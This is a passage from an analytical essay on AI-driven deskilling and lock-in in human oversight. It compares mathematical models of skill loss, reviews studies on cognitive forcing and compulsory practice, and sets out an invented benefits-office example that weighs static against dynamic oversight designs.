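Park and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion with a similar pair of equations. Theirs describe human capability H and the rate of delegation D, and the first is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small number ε (epsilon), normally 0.01, stands for people's capacity to learn again from almost nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and also when those around them delegate more. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both predator and prey populations.

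Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose capability and delegation also varied at random. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They place a critical threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

The threshold appears in the simulation but does not follow directly from the equations, in which the high-skill outcome remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute it to random variation pushing people across the boundary. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks the AI could do. But all the simulated people started with a capability near 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. The starting point matters in a model with two stable outcomes, so a population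 that started with more or less skill could have a different threshold.

It is also hard to say what a K of 0.85 would correspond to in the real world. Park and colleagues divide AI systems' scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. By that measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 with 0.86, and later models have scored higher. But exam scores can overstate how well a system does a job, and Park and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds.

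In the simulation, people kept more skill when the AI was unreliable. At K = 0.9, average capability ended at 0.13 when the AI always worked and at 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure made people do the work themselves. Compulsory practice has a similar effect in the model.

Park and colleagues also consider the objection that people who delegate one task can become better at another. They add a second skill to the model and let people spend the time they save on it. Total capability then rises slightly above its level without AI, but only while the AI is good at one task and poor at the other. Once it is good at both, both skills collapse. The extension covers only skills that an AI can take over, so it does not apply to people who move on to work that AI does badly.

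### Two stable outcomes and true irreversibility

A stable outcome is not necessarily permanent. A caseworker in the low-skill state will not leave it through small experiments, because whenever he judges a file alone, he does worse than the system and goes back to relying on it. His reliance is therefore a lock-in in the weaker sense that it does not reverse by itself, though the office might be able to reverse it.

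In Huang and Vishnoi's model, lost skill can be recovered. If the office withdraws the system and keeps p at zero, the disuse term vanishes and skill rises from any level above zero. Recovery is faster than decline. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates everything takes about 51 units of time to fall from a skill of 0.5 to 0.01, and if she then does everything herself, she returns to 0.5 in about 5.6. She could later use the AI again without losing her skill if she had crossed the boundary and delegated little enough to stay on that side.

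Park and colleagues, by contrast, write that a society that delegated for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. If ε is zero, their equation makes total loss permanent, because it multiplies learning by existing capability, so there is no learning once capability is zero. This multiplication comes from their axiom that learning requires existing capability, so irreversibility depends on an assumption, although they say it is a mathematical result and not an assumption. Huang and Vishnoi's factor θ(1 − θ) would have the same effect at a skill of exactly zero, though nobody in their model who starts above zero ever reaches it.

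With ε at 0.01, recovery is possible, but how long it takes is disputed. Park and colleagues say capability would take about 2,000 units of time to rise from zero to one half, but elsewhere give a recovery time of 77.8. Solving their equation with their stated values gives about 92 for the rise to one half. Learning is very slow at first but speeds up as capability returns, so the initial speed is a poor guide to the total recovery time. If the forgetting rate is 0.05, one of the values they test, total delegation takes about 88 units to reduce capability from 0.8 to 0.01. Recovery would then take about as long as the loss did, rather than centuries for a decade of loss.

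The axiom is doubtful for a single person. Every caseworker who can judge a housing claim had to learn how, and one who forgot would still have the relevant abilities that recruits start with, such as reading and arithmetic. The axiom is more plausible for a whole profession, because beginners learn from people who already have the skill. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction, using an ε of 0.25 for what an individual retains and 0.01 for losses by institutions.

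A third model shows that recovery depends heavily on the learning rule. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated 1,000 people with six skills each, who did tasks alone or with AI. Repeated use of AI could erode their skills, as in the other two models. But the less skill a person has, the more she learns from doing a task alone. Starting from zero, she would be more than halfway to full skill after doing 14 tasks alone that fully exercised it. Nothing in this rule would prevent a person from recovering lost skill.

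Di Santi and Florida simulated people who relied on AI always, never or half the time. Those who always relied on it ended with very little skill and did exactly as well as the AI alone. Those who never did kept the most skill but performed about 27% worse than the AI. Those who relied on it half the time performed 0.6% to 8% worse than the AI, depending on the settings. No group beat the AI, even when the simulation left out the loss of skill. People and AI together did better than either alone only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill improve the assisted result. Preserving a skill therefore does not guarantee that it will be useful while the AI is running.

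The simulation also suggests that the rate of decline can be a misleading measure of lost skill. Di Santi and Florida periodically tested the simulated people without AI and calculated how fast their performance was changing. In the final period this rate was close to zero for every group, including the people who had always relied on AI. That group had probably stopped declining because it had so little skill left to lose.

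### What calibration establishes

Huang and Vishnoi do not claim to have shown that their model's numbers are realistic. Even if fitting the model to data showed this, its structure could still be wrong. They explain how researchers could estimate Δ and κ by giving people random tasks without AI, and they illustrate the method with invented data. They also describe what would count against the model, such as finding that people's early reliance had no effect on their later skill after controlling for their initial skill, or that better AI did not lower the boundary.

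Park and colleagues use data from four studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study and the experiment in which students practised mathematics with GPT-4. They take one figure for the loss of ability from each study and calculate the forgetting rate that would produce it. A 21% fall over 12 weeks, for instance, gives a rate of 0.02 a week. Each fit is perfect because one adjustable number can always reproduce one observation. These fits are therefore not evidence about recovery, or about whether people would go on losing skill at the same rate.

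Park and colleagues' larger test uses 102 national mathematics results from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation with only three adjustable parameters. But it uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, and nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT. Countries where internet use grew also changed in many other ways, and Park and colleagues accept that the results cannot establish causation.

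The test also left out the second equation, in which people delegate more as their capability falls, and this limitation matters more for lock-in. Park and colleagues instead fed the first equation delegation figures from outside the model. The two stable outcomes depend on the feedback in the second equation, so a good fit to the PISA results is no evidence for a threshold or a trap. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not their structural predictions, and that the threshold is a hypothesis. Testing it would require a study that follows people's skill and reliance together, then takes the AI away for long enough to see who recovers.

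### Fixed and adapting reliance as pictures of choice

Huang and Vishnoi do not discuss autonomy, but the difference between fixed and adapting delegation resembles that between the static and dynamic views. If p is fixed, the office can choose how much to delegate and revise that choice after seeing the results. Skill adjusts to each new choice, and past choices have no permanent effect. Delegation could then be treated as reversible, as on the static view, except that skills would take time to return. For example, if an office had delegated 90% of its files, its caseworkers would have a skill of about 0.05 on the day it decided to delegate less.

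If p adapts, a caseworker's choices change his skill, and his skill changes his later choices. Two caseworkers on either side of the boundary may use the same form and system, and have the same power to overrule the system. Both would pass a static inspection, although one is moving toward full skill and the other is on his way to losing all of his. A defender of the dynamic view would want to know which side of the boundary each was on.

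The comparison does not prove the dynamic view right, because the person in the model is always free to delegate less. She loses her skill because she considers only results, and a defender of the static view could say that this is her choice. If she cared enough about her skill, she would act as though delegation carried a penalty, and the boundary would move in her favour.

The static view's knowledge condition would also help somewhat. In the model, someone who overestimates the AI delegates as if it were that good, which enlarges the low-skill region. Accurate information about the system's errors would correct this. It would not help a caseworker who correctly believes that the system is better than he is, and he has the most reason to keep delegating.

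### Lock-in without loss of individual skill

An office can lose the ability to work without an automated system even if no caseworker becomes less skilled. Suppose it once had 20 caseworkers who each judged ten files a day. After installing the system, it keeps the best four and dismisses the rest. The four practise regularly and keep their skills, so the average skill is higher than before. But if the manager turned the system off, they could judge only 40 of the 200 files arriving each day. She could try to rehire the others, but this would get harder each year as they found other work or retired.

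Losing apprenticeships has a slower effect, as experienced staff leave and recruits who never learned the job replace them. Park and colleagues simulate a version of this, in which 2% of people leave in each period and newcomers start with the average capability of those who remain, so each generation begins lower than the last. When newcomers instead start at a fixed level of 0.5, capability still falls, but more slowly. In practice, a training college that did not depend on the office's own staff could slow the decline in the same way.

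Checking only whether individual decisions are reversible can easily miss this kind of lock-in. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. That is sensible for choosing which tasks to delegate, but even if appeals reverse a thousand benefit decisions, the office may still lack the staff to make the next thousand.

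Law can also make reliance on automation harder to reverse. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, considers courts in which human judges work with AI. She argues that turning legal rules into software entrenches them in a new way. The software may be as hard to change as a statute, because agencies get used to it and interest groups lobby to keep it. It may be even harder to change, because people know that legislatures pass laws but may not notice that a program has narrowed their options.

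Automation may make one programmer's reading of the law permanent. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, programs based on the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, and programs based on its intent issued 1.5. If a city adopted one of these programs, drivers and officials might come to see its results as what the law requires.

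Human judges change as they meet new cases and as younger judges replace older ones, whereas an AI system trained on past decisions has to be retrained, which requires a budget and someone to insist on it. Judges may be unable to correct a system that has fallen behind because, Crootof argues, courts would adopt such systems partly to limit judges' discretion to unusual cases. When social attitudes change, the decisions that now seem unfair are no longer unusual, so even a fully competent judge may have no clear ground to override them. Loss of skill could make this worse, as could a change in who wants to be a judge once the job involves less judgement.

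Crootof accepts that a society may have good reasons to make some rules hard to change, as it does with constitutions and treaties. The benefits office might welcome software that no future manager could quietly adjust to refuse more claims. She objects to who decides what becomes permanent. Often a company decides, and it wants to make a profit. Even when an elected legislature decides, it gains power over later voters, who may want something different while the program still applies the old rule.

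## How oversight would be designed under each view

Four parties share oversight in the benefits office. A regulator sets the rules, a developer builds the system, the manager decides how her staff use it, and the caseworkers check what it recommends. Under the static view, each has duties that they can fulfil on the day of a decision. The dynamic view adds duties that last as long as the office uses the system.

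### Notice, a real alternative, an override and an appeal

On the static view, the manager must tell applicants that a system will assess their claims, offer them a caseworker instead, authorise caseworkers to overrule the system, and let applicants challenge the result. The developer must supply a working switch, accurate figures on the system's errors, and a screen on which disagreeing with the system takes no more effort than agreeing. The regulator checks that all this exists. The caseworker must judge the files of applicants who choose a caseworker, and overrule the system when he thinks it is wrong.

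The seven principles for designers in Alfrink's *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy* (2025) include similar features, such as a human override, information about how the system works, and interfaces that do not manipulate people. Alfrink also wants designers to negotiate with the people affected about what autonomy should mean in their situation. Applicants might, for example, tell the office that they care more about having somewhere to explain an odd payslip than about who decides.

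The wording of the notice matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to play clinicians and sort images of invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that made systematic mistakes. They told some students that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases and others, equivalently, that it was right in 80%. Students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and showed less of the AI's bias when they later sorted 25 more images without it. The office should therefore tell people that the system gets eight claims in 100 wrong, not that it gets 92 right. However, the students were in the caseworker's position, and applicants might read such a notice differently.

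An applicant can challenge a refusal only if she can find out what it depended on. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice in work delegated to AI come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test. The office might write that it would have paid if the applicant's high income in March had been a one-off bonus. She could then send proof that it was, and a reviewer could change that fact in the file and see whether the recommendation changed. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own projects and has not tested it in a controlled study. He cites Virginia as a warning, where judges' discretionary decisions followed a racial pattern even when risk scores were identical. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, and only a later statistical study revealed the pattern.

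The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 article that gives its author's own views, says rules should require "a demonstrated ability to override the system" and not just the presence of a reviewer. It does not describe a test, but a manager could, for example, give a caseworker 50 files before he starts the job, some with wrong recommendations, and see how many of the errors he catches. The static view can accept a single test like this as a condition of entry, like a driving test.

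### Duties that continue

Under the dynamic view, the manager would repeat the test at intervals, both with and without the system. She would also reserve some files for unaided work, rotate staff between tasks, train newcomers without the AI at first, and delegate less to the system when competence fell. The regulator would fix a minimum standard in the first year and require the office to report its staff's unaided error rate. The developer would build software that can hide a recommendation until the caseworker has recorded his own view. The caseworker would have to complete the unaided practice and report if he no longer felt able to judge a file.

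Mitchell and colleagues offer the fullest list of such measures, which they call cognitive scaffolding. Developers would build some of them into AI agents, which could, for example, ask the overseer what assumption her approval rests on, or group related actions so that she does not have to approve each one separately. Organisations that use the agents would give overseers breaks, rotate them, and have them regularly work without AI. They would also make sure that overseers don't approve AI output they stand to benefit from.

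Mitchell and colleagues would also plant known errors, or "canaries", in the AI's output. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. Unlike measures that rely on an overseer noticing her own fatigue, planted errors still work after her judgement has weakened. In the benefits office, the manager would have to intercept any planted error that a caseworker approved, so that no applicant lost her benefit because of a test.

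Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. For example, a caseworker who knows that the manager tracks how long he spends on each file can leave one open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues argue for using several measures together but do not test the combination, so the case for it depends on evidence about the individual measures.

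### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Researchers have mostly studied cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, they either had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

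When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time with the ordinary ones. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 8% with the ordinary ones. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

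Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But when asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a gap that could be due to chance. If an office let its staff choose their own interface, those who most needed the protection might go without it. However, the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the less reflective staff would have gained little from them anyway.

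Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

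People prompted to examine the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those prompted to consider changes, but none of the prompts differed significantly from having no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination did not clearly reduce their mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks, and it found that feedback was less accurate after the assumptions prompt than after no prompt. However, this analysis also reversed which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Their raw results suggest at most a modest benefit.

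Reducing mistakes in one session is also different from preserving a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gave participants feedback meant to make them think about how much work they were handing to an AI assistant, and later tested them without AI. They performed close to, but not better than, people who had never had an assistant. In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, later skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they still did themselves. This supports asking people for a first attempt before offering help, though both studies examined short-term learning, not experts' skills over years.

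If an office prompted caseworkers to stop and think about every file, they would soon click through the prompts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests reserving such friction for cases where the stakes or the system's uncertainty are high. But AI systems can be confidently wrong, and those errors would pass without a prompt, so the office could also add prompts to a few randomly chosen files. Developers can also make checking easier. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

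### Warnings, separate roles and reflection

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving users "defeaters", pieces of information that provide a reason to doubt the system's output or to reach a different conclusion. A system could display a warning when a case is unlike its training data, since AI is generally less reliable on unusual cases. With NarxCare, a second program could flag that a vet had prescribed the painkillers. In the benefits office, a warning could appear when an applicant has several small jobs, if the developer knew that the system had been trained on few such claims.

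Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence for defeaters is still lacking. The experiments by Vicente and Matute come closest to a test. A general warning about errors and biases reduced the bias people picked up from the AI, but in the third experiment, people given both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy to do unaided, so an AI that was sometimes wrong could add little. The warnings were also about the AI in general. A warning on a particular file might work better because it shows the caseworker where to look, or worse because he assumes that files without one are safe.

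A more radical proposal changes what the person does. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people do badly when their main role is to correct a machine that is doing the same task. They cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when an AI wrote the first draft. They prefer to give the person an independent task, which they call role specification. When a car only nudges the driver through the pedal and steering wheel, she still does all the driving and her reactions do not slow down. In a breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans separately, and either could send a patient for further checks. This detected more cancers and took less work than the usual reading by two radiologists.

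Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found something similar in simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict between two aircraft, people who had been using less automation resolved it faster. This and the screening study make separate roles the best supported of these proposals, although both studies measured immediate performance. Buijsman and colleagues infer that the radiologist keeps her skills because she continues to read scans as before. This is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows radiologists for years.

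Buijsman and colleagues suggest addressing unnoticed changes in values with "positive friction", pauses that encourage people to reflect on what they care about, though they say the evidence on reflection is limited. Twice a year, the manager could ask caseworkers to explain in writing why they treat missing payslips as suspicious, and compare their answers with those from the first year. Buijsman and colleagues also suggest systems that adapt to each user's values. That might suit a writing assistant, but in a public office an applicant's award would then depend on which caseworker's values the system had learned.

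### Compulsory practice and paternalism

Reserving cases for unaided work is an old idea. According to the review *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, studies showed that people's performance fell quickly when their only job was to watch for failures. Engineers responded with "adaptive automation", in which operators occasionally did small manual tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* revives the idea for AI agents, proposing that systems occasionally give people tasks the systems would otherwise do, purely to maintain the people's skills. It also proposes that experts give detailed reasons for their judgements. The World Economic Forum article compares such practice to pilots flying without autopilot and argues that institutions should require it so that it doesn't depend on good intentions.

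None of these three sources tests whether such practice keeps professionals who use AI competent. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results on this either, but they recommend regular training for high-risk work that people share with AI. They do not think every skill needs it. People can safely let their mental arithmetic decline because calculators are far more reliable than AI and serious calculator failures are easier to spot.

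Some evidence seems to favour doing the opposite when competence falls. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which participants remotely controlled an aerial and a ground vehicle. When they began to miss changes on the display, the system took over part of the work, and their attention improved. But automation relieves overload without restoring a lost skill, so the manager needs to know which problem she has, and she cannot determine that from a single bad day's results.

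A manager can justify compulsory practice because a caseworker holds his role on behalf of applicants, who rely on him to notice a wrong refusal. Pilots likewise have to keep up their manual flying for their passengers' sake, whatever they think of it themselves. If the manager's only reason were to keep the caseworker autonomous, he could reasonably object that the practice is paternalistic, since he is an adult who prefers to work with the system and would happily lose the ability.

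This reply applies to a skill only while the role requires it. If the office gave all checking to a specialist team, the remaining caseworkers would no longer owe applicants an independent judgement, and the case for making them practise would largely disappear. The reply also doesn't justify every way of enforcing practice. The caseworker could accept having to decide some files unaided and still object to software that records his every pause.

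The main worry about training newcomers without AI is that their mistakes could harm other people. Chen, Esposito and colleagues found in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that an AI chatbot could make caseworkers more accurate, particularly newer staff. Training recruits without AI would therefore withhold it from the staff whose work it improves most. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a compromise in which software tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what they can already do. The AI would help at first and gradually withdraw.

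*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tests a related idea for tasks in which a person and a machine share control. Its intended uses include performance driving and surgical training. The machine steers the user toward situations where she is likely to learn, which helped prevent loss of skill while keeping performance high. Judging a housing claim is a different kind of skill, so a benefits office would have to run its own trial.

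### The benefits office under both designs

All figures for the office in this example are invented. The office receives 20,000 claims a year and has 20 caseworkers. The system gets 8% of claims wrong, and a caseworker working alone in year one gets 14% wrong. A file costs €30 with the system and €60 without it. Caseworkers always follow the system's advice when they have it.

Real human error rates can be much higher than 14%. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect, and estimated error rates for one federal workers' compensation system range from 20% to 40%. An office with rates like these would have to improve its caseworkers' judgement before that judgement was worth preserving.

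Under the static design, 2% of applicants tick the box, so caseworkers judge 400 files a year unaided, or 20 each. By year six, their unaided error rate has risen to 30%.

The dynamic design adds 2,000 randomly chosen files, about two a week for each caseworker. Caseworkers record their decisions on these files before anyone sees the system's recommendations, and a senior colleague settles any disagreements. Each caseworker also takes a yearly test on 50 closed files for which a panel of specialists has established the correct outcomes. The table is based on the assumption that this is enough practice to keep caseworkers' error rate at 14%.

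| Invented figures | Static design, year one | Static design, year six | Dynamic design, year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a caseworker judges unaided | 400 (2%) | 400 (2%) | 2,400 (12%) |
| Error rate with the system | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Unaided error rate | 14% | 30% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions a year | 1,624 | 1,688 | 1,604 |
| Cost a year | €612,000 | €612,000 | €761,200 |
| Trigger for action | Missing notice, box, override or appeal | The same | The same, or more than 10 wrong answers out of 50 |

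The dynamic design costs 24% more than the static one and prevents 84 wrong decisions a year, at an extra cost of nearly €1,800 each. A manager who cared only about accuracy might do better to spend the money on improving the system. The dynamic design looks better if the system might fail. A month without the system would produce about 230 wrong decisions under the dynamic design and 500 under the static one. Competent caseworkers might also catch some of the system's mistakes in ordinary files, a benefit the table leaves out.

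A test of 50 files is small enough that some caseworkers would fail by chance. A caseworker whose true error rate is still 14% has about an 8% chance of getting more than ten wrong, so in an office of 20, one or two people whose skills had not declined would fail every year. The manager should therefore retest anyone who fails before acting. Anyone who fails twice would practise on closed files and, until they pass, would not decide alone for applicants who tick the box. If the office's average error rate rose above 18%, the manager would double the share of reserved files and stop extending the system to new kinds of claim.

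Nobody knows whether one file in ten is enough practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the settings used earlier, handing 90% of files to the system would leave caseworkers with almost no skill. The manager should treat one in ten as a first guess and change it when the test results come in.

Applicants have a stronger objection than caseworkers do. If the caseworkers' decisions on the 2,000 reserved files stood, 280 would be wrong, compared with 160 if the system had decided them. The office would have wronged 120 more people so that its staff could practise, and none of those people had ticked the box. Replying that caseworkers hold their role on others' behalf strengthens the objection, because people who serve applicants should not practise in a way that harms them.

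The senior colleague's review is meant to remove that cost. Suppose the caseworker and the system are both wrong about 60 of the reserved files. They then disagree about 320, because the caseworker alone is wrong about 220 and the system alone about 100. If the senior colleague settles 240 of these correctly, 80 wrong decisions remain. Adding the 60 shared mistakes gives 140, which is 20 fewer than the system would have made. She must settle more than 220 correctly to do better than always following the system, and the manager should check that she does.

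If she does not, the office can move all practice to closed files, where mistakes harm nobody. It would then pay for 2,000 judgements that decide no claims. Caseworkers might also take less care over a file, and so learn less, when nobody's rent depends on it.

### When the system is far better than people

Suppose the system's error rate falls to 1%, which is plausible given how quickly AI has improved. According to the World Economic Forum article, the leading model in 2026 scored about 94% on a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score roughly 65%. At a 1% error rate, the system would be wrong about 20 of the 2,000 reserved files. If the caseworker made ten of the same mistakes and 270 others, the two would disagree about 280 files, and the system would be right about 270 of them. The senior colleague would have to settle more than 96% of the disagreements correctly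 to match the system. Practice on live files would then almost certainly harm applicants.

A defender of the dynamic view can reply that someone must still be able to tell whether the system's error rate really is 1%. The rate might rise after a change in the law, and the office cannot rely on the system's own assessment to detect this. Someone must also hear appeals about facts the system never received, and judge questions on which reasonable people differ.

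These are good reasons to keep some people competent, but not all 20 caseworkers. Four or five specialists could check samples, hear appeals and judge the files of applicants who tick the box. A second, independently built system could cover most breakdowns. For claims that depend only on whether an applicant's income is below the limit, even the specialists' unaided judgement might add only a check on the first system's figures, which the second system could also provide.

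Under the static view, a specialist team would be enough as long as it could handle everyone who ticked the box. Under the dynamic view, the office would also have to train the team's successors. This would mean hiring recruits before the present team retired and paying them for years to practise on closed files that the system could have judged better.
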